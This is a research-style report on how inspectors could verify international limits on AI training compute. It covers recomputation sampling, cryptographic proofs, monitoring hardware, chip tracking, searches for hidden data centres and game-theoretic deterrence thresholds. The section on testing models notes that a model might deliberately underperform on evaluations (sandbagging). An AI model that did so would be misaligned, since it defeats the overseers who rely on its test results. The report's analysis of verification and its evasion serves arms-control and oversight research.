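Kimpson's result is impressive for a first test, but it comes from one chip running a very small model (168 million parameters) and from disguises that didn't adapt to the detector. If every chip at the example site gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, there would be about 27,000 false alarms a day. That rate is a poor estimate because it is based on one alarm. Since a large run uses many chips, inspectors could also choose to respond only when many chips gave the alarm together.

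The method also relies on the original recordings of permitted work. Leaving some of that work out can set off almost constant alarms, which at least alert inspectors to a problem. But if the owner corrupts the recordings, the detector can miss training without any outward sign. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the original recording session as closely as anything that followed.

### Rechecking a random sample

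Once the owner has committed to a record, inspectors can choose segments of it at random and have them recomputed. A segment might be a single answer from a chatbot. If the declared model doesn't produce the declared answer when given the declared question, that part of the record is wrong.

Suppose that 1% of segments are false and inspectors recheck 300. Each segment they pick has a 99% chance of being true, so the chance that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This gives

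chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, builds a design for a whole site around this kind of recheck. The chances for other sample sizes come from Cankaya's draft:

| Segments rechecked | Chance of a catch if 1% are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
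| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The calculation assumes that the owner can't predict or influence which segments are chosen, and that rechecking a false segment always exposes it. If rechecking exposed only half of the false segments it covered, the 95% would fall to 78%.

Larger sites need more checks because an agreement limits the absolute size of a training run, and a run of a given size is a smaller share of a larger site's work. The sample would not need to grow if the aim were to detect a fixed percentage of false work. At the example site, a run at the ceiling would take up a tenth of the month's computation, and 29 checks would have a 95% chance of finding it if all segments were the same size. At a site a hundred times larger, the same run would be a thousandth of the work, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks, which is still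 a very small sample of the month's work.

All of these segments come from the declared site's own record. The owner could pass every check while doing the forbidden training on chips in another building. Checking more segments wouldn't reveal this, so inspectors would have to find the other building.

An honest owner can also fail the check. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and slightly alter a model's answer. If this made one honest segment in a thousand fail, then by the same arithmetic a sample of 300 would have a 26% chance of containing at least one failure. To prevent this, the owner can log whatever affects the rounding, such as the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests processed together. Cankaya has reproduced a model with 4 billion parameters exactly in this way. Cankaya and colleagues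 also point to DeepSeek's V4, a large commercial model whose developers report repeatable results with little loss of speed.

Training is harder to recheck because, as a commenter on Cankaya's draft pointed out, each step depends on the state left by the step before, so inspectors can't easily recompute one step in isolation. Cankaya suggests starting with checks on running models and relying on audits of finished models until training checks are ready. That would suit the example site, whose owner says no training takes place there. It would be less useful at a site with permission to train, where inspectors need to confirm that an approved run stayed within its terms.

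Cryptography could eventually replace recomputation. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a particular computation gave a particular result, and others can check it without seeing the model or the data. These proofs are slow to produce; Cankaya's draft cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).

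Sampling reduces that burden. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's work was false. These figures are for running a fairly small model. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that proofs could cover training too, but say that no technical means of verifying training exists yet.

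### Testing the models

Some agreements would restrict what a model can do or require tests before its release. Inspectors would then have to examine the model itself. Testing could also help check compliance with a simple compute limit. If a model is much more capable than its declared training would explain, the owner may have hidden part of the run, or may have found a better training method.

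Inspectors first have to know that they are testing the right model. MIRI suggests running tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can prove which program it is running. This could confirm that the tested model has the same weights as the one the owner trained or deployed, exposing any weaker substitute. But current chips may not be secure enough against a determined government. Inspectors also need good tests, and MIRI thinks that in 2026 AI capabilities were still advancing faster than evaluators could measure them. Because tests may miss capabilities and a model might even underperform on purpose (sandbagging), a low score is weak evidence that the owner kept to the limit.

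### Who builds the monitor?

Almost every check after the initial count needs equipment that one side may not trust. The owner may suspect that equipment made in the inspectors' country leaks secrets, while the inspectors may suspect that equipment made in the owner's country gives false readings. A chip that both sides trust is the obvious solution, but it is hard to make because neither can be sure that the other didn't tamper with the design or the factory.

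A survey by Ilhan and colleagues (2026), cited by Cankaya and colleagues, concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Some sabotage doesn't change the circuit's visible layout. According to Cankaya's draft, nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

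Cankaya would instead let each side use devices that only it trusts, and connect them with parts simple enough for both to inspect. The most important of these parts is an optical splitter, which contains no electronics that anyone could sabotage. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibres fused together so that a signal entering one comes out of both.

A hash leaving the site would pass through several such checks. The inspectors' device computes the hash from the traffic and sends it down a fibre, where a splitter gives the owner a copy. The owner still has the traffic, so it can compute the hash too and confirm that the device sent nothing else. The owner's equipment then retransmits the hash at times the owner chooses, to remove any message the device may have hidden in the timing of its signal. Another splitter lets the inspectors confirm that the owner hasn't changed the hash.

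The gateway also needs random numbers, and neither side would accept numbers the other had picked. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random.

Recomputation would take place in a sealed facility inside the data centre. The facility would hold at least three small clusters: one that the owner trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one that a third party trusts. All three would perform the same check, and no result would leave unless all three produced the same one. The heavy computation needs commercial AI chips, which neither side can fully trust. A simpler, trusted device would give those chips the input but withhold the owner's declared answer, so that a rigged chip couldn't fake a match.

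This arrangement requires less trust in the chips but more guards, cameras and searches, since a secret line out of the building would bypass the gateway. The gateway can also leak. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, hidden data leaving through the gateway of a 200,000-chip site could add up to a one-terabyte model in under three days. Reproducing the site's output exactly would prevent most of this leakage, so the rounding problem affects security as well as the rate of false alarms.

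### Combining the checks

Every method so far has a weakness that another might cover. Baker and colleagues organise the methods into six layers, based on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. The first layer is security features inside the AI chips. The next two, which use devices outside the chips, are network taps and sensors for quantities such as power. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any layer could verify compliance alone, so a cheating participant would have to defeat all six.

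The layers may be less independent than that suggests. Taps and sensors would both probably need trusted clusters to analyse their data, so a flaw in those clusters could undermine both layers. Whistleblowers don't depend on this equipment, which may be the best reason to combine them with technical monitoring. But a whistleblower programme works only if someone who knows about the violation is willing to report it.

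Baker and colleagues also designed their scheme for activity that uses thousands of chips for several months, but a training run at the MIRI draft's limit could finish within days. Evidence that can reveal the largest training runs may be too weak to enforce a limit that low.

In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues asked in *Verification for International AI Governance* whether verification could work under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers can split a training run across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for work they need to keep secret but a treaty might still have to cover.

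Harack and colleagues propose putting simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in every relevant data centre and using a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to run agreed checks on private data. Lawfare describes the general idea: one party runs agreed code on its own data, and the other sees only the result but can be sure that the right code ran on the right data. Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort.

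Another approach puts the monitoring beside each chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that shares a secure enclosure with an AI chip and checks the chip's work against agreed rules. Manufacturers could build it into new hardware or add it to existing machines. One worked example counts FLOP across many chips, as a training limit requires. The processor has less to do than the AI chip, so it may be easier to secure, but both sides would still have to trust it. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes building on security features already in use. It would combine proofs from individual components with tamper-evident cameras and entry logs to show the state of a whole site.

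American and Chinese researchers now have some common ground on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other authors that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Inspector visits, zero-knowledge proofs and network taps seem to be respective examples. Shih, Song and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing. The paper gives officials a shared set of terms, though it is not a government position.

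### How much of this exists?

The stages and estimates below come from the developers and researchers already named. They cover different goals, from building a demonstration device to building a system that two rival states would rely on, which is much harder.

| Method | Stage in late 2026 | Estimated time to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, tamper checks and cameras | Available, but not in use for an AI treaty | Almost immediate, given access |
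| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | In use in other fields | Little preparation |
| Security features inside chips | In commercial use, but not secure enough against states | No date |
| Current sensors | Prototype on one chip | No date |
| Traffic-hashing gateway | Design and software simulation | A few months for a demonstration |
| Recomputing the work of running models | Prototype | 18 months for a pilot that has faced attack |
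| Recomputing training | Research | No date |
| Memory wipes | Early experiments | No date |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prototypes for running models; proposals for training | No date |
| Guarantee processors | Design | No date |
| Monitoring hardware with a jointly verified data centre | Design | Five years of serious effort |

The gateway simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a single line into a large data centre can carry 100 billion. Cankaya and colleagues expect specialised hardware to close that gap, and cite equipment that already processes traffic at such speeds.

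Two pilots should provide better evidence. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a system under construction that combines network taps with rechecks of running models on a rack of H200s, but Amodo has not published results. Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. The pilot will test claims about where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute will plan attacks on the system without showing Lucid the details, and the project will publish the results even if the system fails. Lucid says nobody knows how to scale the method from two servers to 100,000 chips, and it doesn't regard the system as good enough for a treaty.

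Lucid also reports Amodo's assessment that, across the wider field, the algorithms have made significant progress but work on secure recomputation servers, tap installation and physical security is not on track. Teams had not begun trying to break the recomputation systems. This is a serious gap, because a method that works with a cooperative owner may fail against a government that has spent months looking for its flaws.

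The field is small enough for more money to make a large difference. Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work full time on verification technology and total spending so far is below £15 million. Milton runs Amodo and is asking the British government to invest, so he has an interest in making the shortage look severe. Related research attracts more people. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

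States can begin with an incomplete verification system. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends setting one up early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly if the political will appears. If two governments reached an agreement now, they could start with chip counts, cameras and interviews, then install taps and sensors as these proved effective. Until then, inspectors could say with some confidence how many chips a declared site had, but they would rely heavily on its owner to tell them what those chips had done.

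## Could a hidden training project be found?

To find a site that a government has not declared, other states can track AI chips from the factory and notice when some go missing. They can also search for buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat, or hear about the project from someone who worked on it.

### Following the chips

New AI chips are fairly easy to count because they are so hard to make that few companies can do it. TSMC does almost all of the advanced manufacturing, three firms dominate the special memory the chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could put cameras in the factories, count the parts at each stage, check that the factory scraps its faulty chips, and follow the good ones to declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that no government could build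 a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex. Counting chips from a known factory is harder if the factory is in the suspect's own country. China, for example, makes AI chips, and inspectors would need its permission to count them.

The bigger problem is the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public count of the world's AI chips. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That would still be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal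 where they are. Epoch has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large ones.

If states tracked every new chip from the day an agreement began, any hidden stock could only shrink as its chips wore out. A government that meant to cheat would therefore set chips aside beforehand. This is a good reason to start keeping records before there is a treaty, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends.

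Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres, partly because they doubt a search would work. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, and that twenty such clusters might together do the work of one site with 100,000. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of existing data centres have enough spare power to host one secretly or could be converted. A search would also turn up many irrelevant buildings. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80% of the electricity used in data centres went on work other than AI, and some of the buildings ran governments' classified networks. Inspectors who got inside would still have to look for AI chips. By contrast, fewer than twenty factories make the chips. Scher and Thiergart would still watch for new data centres, but as a supplement to tracking chips.

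US export controls are a real-world test of chip tracking. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI compute in China.

Epoch reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered that total because some allegations might be false, then scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. The medians are close, at 530,000 and 700,000, but the first estimate depends on a guess that investigators had noticed about a quarter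 of the smuggling. Epoch based that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

Other investigations also found a lot of smuggling, though its scale is uncertain. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. American prosecutors allege that a single scheme at the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth, nearly two hundred times as much.

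Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Chip tracking is meant to expose this kind of gap between a buyer's purchases and its stock. The comparison doesn't show where the other roughly 50,000 processors went, and nobody has proved that they reached China.

An agreement should work better than export controls, because China never accepted those controls and its law allows dealers to sell the chips. Under a treaty, both governments would have to report their chip stocks to each other. However, the cheat might be a government, which could hide chips far better than a dealer with a shell company. The smuggling figures mainly show how poor today's records are, and any agreement would have to start from those records.

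### Looking for buildings

In a satellite image, the feature that gives a data centre away is usually its cooling equipment, and smaller sites have less distinctive equipment, as the figures from Koopmanschap and Barten show:

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling | Buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Much larger commercial buildings |
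| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Almost any shop or office |

A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and a building that small rarely has a row of cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who used a program to pick out data centres from satellite images. It recognised every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is small, and intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and more analysts. But nobody was trying to hide these buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government were trying to hide a site, observers couldn't rule out one with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

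Infrared images can show whether a building is in use. In December 2025, SatVu, a company that sells thermal satellite images, published one of a large data centre in Texas that showed activity in its cooling systems and substations (SatVu, 2025). The data centre belongs to a bitcoin mining company. Bitcoin mines, like AI data centres, turn large amounts of electricity into heat around the clock, and the United States alone has at least 137 of them, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. Inspectors can therefore use thermal images to identify buildings worth visiting, but not to determine what the computers inside are doing.

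Electricity records have the same weakness, and it gets worse at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. A suspected government could also withhold or falsify the records, and a project with its own power station wouldn't appear in them. The AI Futures Project's scenario includes a secret Chinese programme under a hydroelectric dam, and Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more. Each year, chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. If that continues, work that needs 10 megawatts today will need about 2.4 in three years.

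A data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers may know about a site that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' public statements and private records, and checking whether a company's account of its spending is plausible. For example, they would look more closely at a leading AI developer that claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. They concede that a well-guarded site in an unusual place, such as under the sea, would be hard to find even with all these methods.

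Satellite images are most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, recommends them as one method among several. Better images will mostly add to the list of suspicious buildings if inspectors can't visit them.

### Insiders and the historical record

The Soviet Union ran the largest secret weapons programme ever to violate an arms control treaty. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned biological weapons from 1975, and then expanded its work on them. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government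 blamed contaminated meat, and outside experts argued about the cause for years.

The programme's scale became clear to Western governments only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and revealed much more. It took about fourteen years for insiders to expose the programme, whereas a hidden AI cluster might need only weeks to complete a training run. The convention had no inspectors, so the case is better evidence of the limits of intelligence than of the limits of inspection.

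Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and during the 1980s International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraqi scientists did undeclared work elsewhere in the same complex and at other sites. When the Gulf War bombing began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites. After the war, inspectors with much wider powers found more than twenty.

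Iraq escaped detection partly because it enriched uranium with calutrons, enormous electromagnetic machines that few people were looking for because most experts had considered them obsolete since the Manhattan Project. Inspectors tracked them down in the summer of 1991 with the help of a defector and satellite images, and in September they seized documents on bomb design. An AI treaty could miss covert training in a similar way if it listed the chips that inspectors must count and a cheat used something else. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has already had to revise its definition of an advanced AI chip.

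Iraq also shows that a determined search can succeed when inspectors can go anywhere, question scientists and read files, and when intelligence agencies tell them where to start. The inspectors had that access because Iraq had lost a war. The agency later asked countries to accept broader inspections in peacetime, under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, but the protocol gives inspectors much less power than they had in Iraq in 1991.

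Insiders can also be wrong or dishonest. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials relied on an Iraqi engineer's account of mobile germ laboratories that did not exist.

A hidden AI project would need fewer people than Biopreparat, but they would be conspicuous. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress at the frontier. If dozens of them stopped publishing and their former colleagues didn't know where they had gone, foreign intelligence services would probably notice. A whistleblower programme gives such people, or the electricians who wire the building, a safe way to report what they know. It is much harder to convince them that reporting is safe in a country where revealing a state secret leads to prison. As AI systems take over more of the research, a hidden project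 will need fewer people, which leaves fewer who might reveal it.

### How large could it be?

The AI Futures Project has made the most specific public estimate. It considers a scenario in which China starts diverting chips a year before an agreement begins, and both China's concealment and the United States' search are competent. Its median estimate is that China could collect about 0.5% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, with an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4%. It treats the chance of detection after the agreement begins separately. The group thinks a covert American project could probably collect a similar share, although it has studied that case less closely, and says that neither country may be likely to try.

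The estimate depends heavily on judgement. Team members had different intuitions about it, and the group lists covert projects among the subjects it most wants researched further. A member of MIRI's governance team guessed, more loosely, that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under MIRI's own proposal, and prefaced the guess with "Nobody knows".

One branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario assumes that at the start of 2029 a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. To rule out a project of that size, inspectors would have to account for 99.75% of the world's AI compute. Epoch has so far traced the owners of 78% of chips.

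A quarter of one percent is still a great deal of computing. At 40% of full speed, in a year of 31.5 million seconds, the hidden chips could perform

500,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31,500,000 ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

If all the hidden chips could work on one job, they would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half. Two more lenient proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP, which the chips would reach in about two months. Training Grok 4, one of the largest publicly known runs of 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a twelfth of the hidden project's yearly total. Comparisons with 2026 are less exact because leading developers seldom publish how much compute they use to train their models. As a rough guide, the hidden project's 500,000 H100-equivalents are about three-quarters of what xAI, the developer of Grok, had at the end of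 2025.

Whether the hidden project would have enough computing power depends on what other projects are doing. In the AI Futures Project's plan, declared projects have about 100 million H100-equivalents for AI research and development. The hidden project would have one chip for every 200 of theirs, and the group expects it to progress slowly. But if an agreement halted AI at a fixed level, the hidden project would only have to pass that level, not keep up with other projects, and 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year would be ample.

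The group considers the danger significant even under its own plan. One of the plan's authors estimates a chance of around 20% that a covert project would overtake the declared ones, or be on course to, in the first ten years. The same author puts the chance of an open breakdown of the agreement at about 50%.

### Adding the sources together

No single source is very reliable, but a hidden project has to escape all of them. Suppose that chip records, satellite images, electricity data and insiders each have a 30% chance of revealing a particular project within a year. These figures are only an illustration. If the sources succeed or fail independently of each other,

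chance that at least one finds the project = 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

In practice, the four sources wouldn't be independent. A government that is careful about one kind of evidence will usually be careful about the others, and putting a project on a remote military base makes it harder to see, visit and hear about. Suppose that half of all hidden projects are careless, and each source has a 50% chance of finding them, while the other half are careful, and each source has a 10% chance. Each source still finds 30% of projects on average. But the four sources together would find 94% of the careless projects and only 34% of the careful ones, or 64% overall.

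| How the sources fail | Found within one year | Found within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 76% | 99% |
| Careless projects 50% per source, careful ones 10% | 64% | 86% |
| Careless projects 60% per source, careful ones 0% | 49% | 50% |
| All four succeed or fail together each year | 30% | 66% |

In the third row, waiting longer hardly helps, because by then the only projects still hidden are those no source can detect. This matters because a government that risks breaking a treaty on frontier AI is unlikely to be careless. Records of past cases can also make detection look easier than it is, because they leave out the cases nobody found.

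States should combine sources that a cheat would have to defeat in different ways. Satellite images and electricity records both depend on a building's power consumption, so a very efficient or well-disguised site could escape both. A technician who objects to the project could still report it, however little power the site uses. Chip records from a factory in a third country are also valuable, because the suspected government can't easily alter them.

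### Two trends in the cheat's favour

Searching for large buildings works best if frontier training has to happen in one place, which is becoming less true. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and researchers keep finding ways for distant groups of chips to work together with less communication between them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run split between twenty sites at 30% extra cost, which a government determined to cheat could easily afford.

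MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that this trend had exposed a loophole in its own draft treaty. A cheat could have collected thousands of chips in groups too small to require registration, and if inspectors found one group, its owner could have denied that it was part of anything larger. MIRI tightened the definition of a registered cluster, which by its estimate nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme and makes the cheat use five times as many sites. The scheme would then need tens of thousands of sites, all of which technicians would have to visit, and MIRI thinks someone would reveal it.

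This argument is convincing for a network of tiny sites but weaker for a state with twenty medium-sized ones, which would need far fewer technicians. Those sites would break the registration rule, but each could be small enough for satellites to miss. Chip tracking still works, because 100,000 missing chips leave the same gap in the records whether they are in one building or twenty.

Ordinary computers are less of a worry. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that slow communication and limited memory make many small chips much less useful together than their total speed suggests. Scher and Thiergart add that whistleblowers or intelligence services would probably notice anyone buying and pooling consumer chips on the necessary scale.

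More efficient algorithms are a greater threat to chip tracking. If the compute needed to train a given model falls to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. The project would shrink from a size satellites can usually find to one they usually can't. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden sites will become unworkable before either tracking new chips or monitoring declared ones does.

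Efficiency gains also help the declared projects, and whoever has the most chips can usually benefit most. The AI Futures Project prefers growth in compute partly because guards can secure chips but not ideas. The open research in its plan would still help a covert project. One author estimates that such a project could use 38% of the declared world's progress if all research were public, compared with 7% if researchers worked in sealed laboratories.

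An agreement that lasts for years would have to account for chips that its inspectors missed at the start. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after three years 500,000 hidden chips could do what 13.5 million can do today. Some of the hidden chips would have failed by then, but there is no good estimate of how many.

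## How likely must detection be to deter cheating?

Inspectors may be able to deter a hidden training project even if they can't be sure of detecting it. Train passengers in Munich face a similar choice when they decide whether to buy a ticket, and Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works out how often the transport authority needs to check them. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine for travelling without one is €60, a passenger who never pays breaks even when inspectors check 5% of journeys. If they check more often, buying tickets is cheaper, even though a fare-dodger would still get away with it on most days.

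Game theorists call this an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who would gain by breaking a rule and plans the violation with the inspector in mind. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the earliest studies in the 1960s, and researchers later applied the method to auditing and environmental monitoring (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

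### The break-even chance

Suppose a state is thinking of breaking an AI agreement while its rival complies. It gets C if both go on complying, T if it cheats successfully, and R if the rival finds out in time and both return to an open race. If q is the chance of timely detection,

expected payoff from cheating = qR + (1 − q)T

Complying is at least as good when C is no smaller than this, which means

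q ≥ (T − C) ÷ (T − R)

The top of the fraction is the temptation to cheat, and the bottom is the difference in payoff between getting away with cheating and getting caught. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, T was 5, C was 4 and R was 2, so a one-in-three chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating.

Avenhaus gives the same rule for arms control treaties, treating the payoff from compliance as zero. If a state gains d by cheating undetected and loses b if caught, the chance of detection must exceed d ÷ (b + d) to deter it. That chance must be more than one-half if the penalty equals the gain, but only more than one-quarter if the penalty is three times the gain.

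Detection has to come early enough for the other parties to respond. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines a "critical time", the longest a violation can go unnoticed before the agreement fails in its purpose. The equivalent for an AI agreement is the response window, which runs from the start of a violation to the last moment at which the other parties can restore their position.

### A pause between two countries

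In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI for 36 months, with one six months behind the other. Each values survival at 1 and strategic control over its rival at 4. They expect to share that control equally unless one cheats successfully. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A catastrophe destroys everything of value, and its likelihood depends on how many countries are racing.

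| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It cheats and gets away with it (T) | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other cheats | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is therefore

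(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

Detection deters cheating only if the cheat believes its rival would respond. In the example, the rival would respond, because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by restarting its own programme and only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

Gan treats monitoring as a steady rate of discovery. If inspectors would make m findings a month against a country that was cheating, and the response window lasts w months, then

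chance of timely detection = 1 − e^(−mw)

The window at the start of the pause is 12 months, so a rate of 0.032 findings a month gives the required 32% chance of detection. This is quite weak monitoring, because a cheat would have about a 3% chance of being discovered each month and would go undetected for 31 months on average.

Gan's 32% threshold applies to the chance of detection that a cheat expects to face, which may be lower than the average. In the earlier illustration with four sources of evidence, a careful project faced only a 34% chance of discovery within a year, which barely meets the threshold. If careful projects left no evidence, inspectors could catch every careless cheat without deterring the careful ones.

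### Deterring a cheat and knowing there isn't one

A country that cheats despite a 32% risk of detection will go undetected 68% of the time. This doesn't matter if both governments weigh the odds as Gan assumes, because then neither will cheat. But a government can't see its rival's payoffs, so it may want evidence that the rival is complying as well as a theoretical reason to expect compliance.

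Weak monitoring provides little evidence that a participant is complying. Suppose American officials think there is a 10% chance that China is cheating, and monitoring finds no violation in a year. If the monitoring had a 32% chance of detecting cheating that year, they should lower their estimate only to 7%, compared with about 1% if it had a 90% chance.

That second level of monitoring is expensive. To hold a cheat's chance of success to 10% over a 12-month window, the rate of findings has to be

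ln(10) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.19 a month

In Gan's example, monitoring costs each country 27 times the monthly detection rate. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than an open race (2.5 instead of 1.0), so neither country would pay for a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. At that rate, a cheat would still succeed about half the time. Assurance requires a rate more than three times as high, which would cost each country 5.2, about twice the value of the pause.

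An agreement could therefore deter cheating yet leave each government unsure whether the deterrence had worked. The nuclear record is ambiguous in a somewhat similar way. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the strongest widely used verification systems have had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Good deterrence would produce few attempts, but with so few cases, nobody can work out what share of cheats the systems would have caught.

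### Why the time to respond runs out

A pause stops capability research, but in Gan's example the countries keep building data centres, and their compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that a country needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast, so the speed at which a cheat could do research doubles every year. A secret programme that began two years into the pause would start from the same level of capability as one that began on the first day, but could do research four times as fast.

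At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would take 12 months to catch up with the leader, even though it is six months behind. About 81% of its initial progress comes from copying methods the leader has already developed, and less is left to copy as the gap closes. Later in the pause, its own research can close the remaining gap faster.

| Months into the pause | Months for the follower to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Would both countries pay? |
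|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

A finding that takes ten months would be early enough at the start of the pause and too late a year into it. The countries can compensate with more monitoring until the required rate passes the 0.056 that they are willing to pay for. A 32% chance of detection requires the rate and the window to multiply to 0.383, so

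shortest workable window = 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months

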